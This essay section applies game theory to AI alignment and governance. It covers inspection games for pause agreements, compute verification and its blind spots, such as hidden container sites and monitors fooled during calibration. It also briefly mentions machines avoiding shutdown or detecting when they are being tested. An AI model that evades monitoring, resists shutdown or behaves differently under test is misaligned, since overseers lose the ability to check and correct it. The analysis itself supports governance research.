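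Role-playing was the best method in Green's studies, but it is limited when one of the parties is a superintelligence. Students could stand in for nurses and football players because they know what it is like to want more money or to resent a boss, and they could equally well play the executives and officials in the AI race. Nobody knows what it is like to be a superintelligence, and if a language model played that role, the experiment would measure how that language model behaves.

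## Which alignment problems suit formal models

Alignment problems differ in how well people know the players' aims and in whether anyone can write the rules. The table applies the six questions from the first section to the main models. The last column also shows whether each model's main result still holds after small changes.

| Model | Players | Options | Aims | Knowledge | Reasoning | Who sets the rules | Does the result survive? |
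|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | A person and a machine | Act, switch off or wait | Both want what is good for the person | She knows the action's value, the machine doesn't | Machine exact, person may err | The designers | Partly: in Neth's hotel, a 1.2% error rate is enough to overturn it |
| Conflict | Humanity and an AI | Attack or ignore, later trade | Each pursues its own goals | Both know all the payoffs | Both exact | Nobody, then a legislature | No: modest changes in payoffs produce a different game |
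| Race | Rival developers or states | How much safety to give up for speed | Winning and avoiding disaster | Varies by version | All exact | Nobody | Partly: less enmity always lowers the risk, but more rivals can raise or lower it |
| Debate | Two or more AIs and a judge | Tell the truth or lie | Winning the verdict | Debaters know more than the judge | Debaters exact, judge may err | The designer | Mostly with two debaters, not with three |
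| Competing providers | Several AI providers and a user | How each model will answer | Biased, but the biases roughly cancel out | Providers know more than the user | All exact in the main version | Partly the user, who picks the advisers | Yes, unless providers share a bias or make deals |
| Preference game | Two copies of an AI system | Any answer to a question | Winning people's comparisons | A model of people's preferences | Training approaches the equilibrium | The developer | Mostly, if people report honestly |

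Having few players doesn't make a result robust. The conflict game has only two players, and its result is the most fragile in the table. The result for competing providers applies to any number of providers.

### What makes a good fit

The earlier sections suggest five conditions under which a formal model is likely to give useful advice.

- The designer sets the rules. Someone who consults AI debaters can give each answer the same speaking time, but nobody can impose such a rule on the United States and China.
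- Someone can list the players and their options. A model of OpenAI's July hacking test would probably have left out the message board and Hugging Face.
- Someone can set or measure the payoffs. Ada and Ben's village council knew the size of its fine because it chose the figure.
- People can check the outcomes. Google DeepMind's researchers could tell that debate training preserved accuracy because they had the answers to the mathematics problems.
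- The result is robust, so an error in the inputs doesn't reverse the advice.

The first condition usually helps with the next three, because whoever writes the rules can define the legal moves, attach rewards to them and record what happens. The result may still be fragile, but a designer who discovers this can change the rules and try again.

### Why the number of parties doesn't decide it

A situation is easier to model when the players' options can be listed, even if there are many players. An auction with a thousand bidders is fairly easy to model because bidders can only name a price, and the auctioneer has announced what will happen next. A dispute between two sisters over their late mother's house is harder. One wants to live in it and the other wants to sell, though she might change her mind if her sister apologised for something that happened years ago. Either sister could also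 bring in a husband or a lawyer, or stop answering the phone, and a modeller can't list everything else they might do.

Suppose the sisters agree that each will secretly write down a price, and the higher bidder will buy the other's half of the house at the price she wrote down. An economist can analyse this because the sisters now have rules for the house, but the model still leaves out the apology.

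Clear rules don't guarantee a good outcome, though. Conitzer's example is the flash crash of 2010, when the Dow Jones index collapsed for no good fundamental reason, largely because of automated trading algorithms. A stock exchange has precise rules and many parties, which makes such a failure easier to study afterwards but didn't prevent this one.

### Inspecting an agreement between developers

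Inspection meets more of the five conditions than most problems between rivals do. Dresher introduced inspection games in 1962, and Kuhn followed in 1963. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces their work to the need to monitor arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. It also describes later models with one inspector and many parties who influence one another.

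Suppose two AI developers agree not to train models above a certain size. Keeping the agreement is worth 0 to a developer, undetected cheating gains it 10, and detection costs it 40. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating brings an average of

10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 10 − 50*p*,

which is below 0 once *p* exceeds 0.2. In general, cheating stops paying when *p* is above the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the cost of detection. If a secret lead were worth 100 instead of 10, the threshold would be 71%.

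The chance of detection depends on how much the inspector checks and how often it spots a fault in what it checks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor that checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and detects 80% of the faulty ones it checks. The auditor has a 32% chance of catching a given fault in one audit and a 68.6% chance over three yearly audits. If the developers' inspector also had an 80% detection rate, it would have to visit six of 20 data centres to exceed the 20% threshold, because visiting five would give it exactly a 20% chance. Later audits would add little if a secret training run lasted three months and did its damage before the inspector returned.

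So far the inspector has simply done its job. But an inspector has costs and can decide not to bother. Suppose that a visit costs it 1 and detects cheating 80% of the time, and that undetected cheating costs it 20. The developer's payoff comes first:

| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Developer cheats | −30, −5 | 10, −20 |
| Developer complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No cell is stable, because one side can always do better by changing its choice. If the developer complies, the inspector saves money by staying away. The developer then cheats, the inspector comes back, and the developer complies again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) shows that a game of this kind has a single equilibrium, in which both sides act at random. Here the inspector visits 25% of the time, so the chance of detection is exactly 20%, and the developer cheats about 6% of the time.

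Raising the developer's penalty for being caught from 40 to 90 halves the rate of visits in this equilibrium, because the inspector can now deter cheating with fewer, but the developer still cheats 6% of the time. Halving the cost of a visit reduces cheating to about 3%.

If the inspector publicly commits to visiting slightly more than 25% of the time, the developer does best by always complying, and the inspector's average loss falls from 1.25 to about 0.25. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies this "inspector leadership" when an inspector has to spread a few visits over a larger number of periods. An international body with a guaranteed budget could make such a commitment, but an agency that has to ask for money every year would find it harder, especially after several years of finding no violations.

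### When the penalty is a restarted race

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), two countries pause the development of frontier AI, and if one catches the other advancing in secret, it restarts its own programme. States could impose this penalty themselves, which matters because no court can fine a superpower.

In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it advances and its rival doesn't respond, and 1.0 in an open race. A country therefore gains 0.7 by cheating undetected and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so the threshold from the formula above is about 32%. The threat to restart is credible because a country that kept waiting while its rival advanced would get only 0.6.

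At that threshold, a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time. Monitoring at that level deters a government that weighs the odds, but it would probably not stop one that went ahead anyway. More monitoring would help, but a country will spend no more on it than it gains from the agreement. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring that either country would pay for gives a 49% chance of detecting a secret advance in time.

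The monitoring also has to improve as the pause goes on. Computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme in the weaker country could catch up with the leader faster. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.7 months after two years. Eventually the monitoring needed to catch it in time costs more than the agreement is worth. Gan's dates for this depend heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is worth its cost |
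|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, the latest date the model covers |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth it |
| Restarting takes a month | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The 18.9-month figure is therefore not a forecast, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the choice of some payoffs. The more robust finding is that the time to respond shrinks during a pause even if the visible gap between the countries stays the same. This is a useful warning about Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040.

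Gan also tries the scenario's estimate that a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. For the first six months, the leader would then rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to do so is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the other side from breaching the agreement. The agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Governments that fear a race more have more reason to sign an agreement but less reason to punish a breach.

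### What inspectors can detect

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives inspectors two tasks: checking that developers use their declared computing power as they claim, and checking that nobody has undeclared computing power. It proposes six largely independent layers of checks, including devices outside the chips, staff interviews and whistleblower programmes. Independence is valuable because two independent checks that each catch cheating 15% of the time, below the 20% threshold, together catch it 28% of the time.

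In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current drawn by a GPU, the type of chip that trains most AI models. A program learned how the current behaved during permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

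One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if 10,000 chips each had a monitor that erred this often, inspectors would face about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Mistakes also weaken deterrence. If an honest developer has a 10% chance of a wrongful penalty, it loses 4 on average, and the threshold for deterring cheats rises from 20% to 28%. Kimpson's method can also miss secret training if the operator did the same kind of training while the program was learning what permitted work looks like.

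Other researchers have worked on ways to prove or record what AI systems do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes software that proves which model wrote a given reply, with an overhead of about 72 times per chip. Such a proof doesn't show what the operator's other chips were doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster of chips, as raw evidence for later checks.

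Undeclared computing is harder to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that searchers can find most sites with computing power equivalent to at least 10,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, mainly because satellites can see their unusual cooling equipment. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and looks like any building with air conditioning. They can't rule out the existence of a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. By their rough estimate, about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips are unaccounted for.

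The inspection game treats the chance of detection as one number, but it may be close to 100% at a monitored data centre and close to zero in a shipping container. A developer that wants to cheat will pick the container if the work can be done there. So the 20% threshold has to hold at the site where cheating is hardest to detect, not just on average across sites. As researchers find ways to do more with fewer chips, smaller hiding places will be enough.

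Much of this technology is unfinished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that proposals for international agreements rely on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade", such as meters built into chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's fallback is to switch off whatever inspectors can't verify, which would be reliable but expensive.

### What the calculation leaves open

The inspection game doesn't determine who inspects. In the White House accord of September, the companies said they would each work with an "independent external auditor", according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor may lose a client by finding a problem, and may not face the loss of 20 that gave the inspector in the table a reason to inspect.

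Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the pact with the agreements that the US government negotiates with companies over foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the pact, the signers say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls.

Rival states would have to agree on an inspector they both trust, and on how much it may see. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but on-site inspectors might also spy. Suppose there were 20 suspicious tremors a year and an inspection always showed whether a tremor was a test. Seven inspections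 would have a 35% chance of catching a single secret test and three would have a 15% chance, so the two offers fall on opposite sides of a 20% threshold. Daley regards both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept, rather than technical ones. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

The game also doesn't define cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that set a strict limit on the computation used to train a model, and the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. Setting a limit on research is even harder. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could enforce a ban on certain research, but deliberately takes no position on where the line should be. The game's table has no row for a developer that works just inside a vague line and so is neither cheating nor complying.

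Finally, someone has to impose the penalty. If a penalty follows only half of all detections, and a developer that escapes it keeps its gain of 10, the threshold doubles to 40%. If a penalty follows fewer than one detection in five, even perfect detection won't deter cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection. Daley wants the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be, but warns that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint.

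### The other problems, in order of fit

Formal models suit training protocols best, ahead of inspection, because the developer writes the rules, sets the rewards and can rerun the whole game. Cai and colleagues describe one type of training in which an attacking program writes prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour and a defending program learns to withstand them. This turns up weaknesses that ordinary training may miss, though many such methods need a lot of computing power and are sensitive to how the training unfolds. The theory can also show which version of a model a guarantee covers. Some training methods come with a proof only that the average of all successive versions approaches the equilibrium, while others have a proof for the final version, which is the one developers would normally release.

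Formal models also suit the problem of raters who misreport their preferences strategically, because a developer can choose how to combine people's reports. Cai and colleagues review research into rules and weightings that would make it in raters' interest to report honestly. The developer can't see what raters want, but it can test a rule on paid volunteers after assigning each a preference. It has less control over what people do outside the system, such as organising a campaign or registering twice.

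In problems about shutdown incentives, designers control the off switch but only partly control the machine's aims. They can measure how often people make mistakes and observe how today's systems respond when someone tries to turn them off. They will learn less from such tests if a machine can detect that it is being tested.

Races between AI companies suit formal models less well. The main companies are easy to name, but nobody sets the rules, and each company's payoff depends on its private belief about how dangerous the technology is. Modellers also have only one race to observe. They will probably make more progress by modelling parts of it, such as an inspection agreement or a rule on what companies must disclose.

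Human-AI coexistence meets almost none of the conditions that make a problem suitable for formal modeling. One of the players doesn't exist yet, its options are open-ended, and nobody could safely run a trial. A model can still expose a bad argument, as Salib and Goldstein's did for the idea that giving AIs only a right not to be harmed would bring lasting peace.

Deciding whose values count is the problem least suited to formal models, because a modeller has to specify the players before analysing the game.

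### Combining the methods

Few real problems meet all five conditions, but other methods can supply some of what a model lacks. Researchers can use fieldwork and role-play to identify the players and their moves, a model to check the incentives, and a trial to test whether the result holds in practice.

Auction designers have worked in roughly this way. In 1990 New Zealand sold rights to radio frequencies by sealed bid, with the winner paying the second-highest bid. In theory, a bidder's dominant strategy is to bid exactly what the rights are worth to it. But competition was thin and the government set no minimum price, so one company that bid NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6. When the United States began auctioning radio licences in 1994, economists designed a sale that offered many licences at once and let bidders see the current offers and raise their own in each round. Experimenters at the California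 Institute of Technology ran trial auctions beforehand. The first sale raised about $617 million for ten licences.

The parts of a formal model of AI agreements exist, but nobody has combined them. Plan A describes a scenario with players and moves, Gan checked the incentives in it, and Kimpson tested a sensor that inspectors might use. But Gan's game requires the probability of detecting a secret programme anywhere in a country. Kimpson's test doesn't provide that, because it covered only known hardware and five ways of hiding training that he devised himself.

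A fuller attempt might begin by asking former weapons inspectors and data-centre engineers, who know how people hide things, to play the developers, the inspectors and an employee who has noticed something odd. One of them would probably think of a move that no model includes, such as blaming a missing recording on a power cut. The modeller could add that move and calculate whether it benefits the player who makes it. Then engineers could try to hide a training run in a working data centre and win a cash prize if the inspectors miss it.

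The people in charge would also have to act on the result, which the executives of Green's electricity company failed to do.
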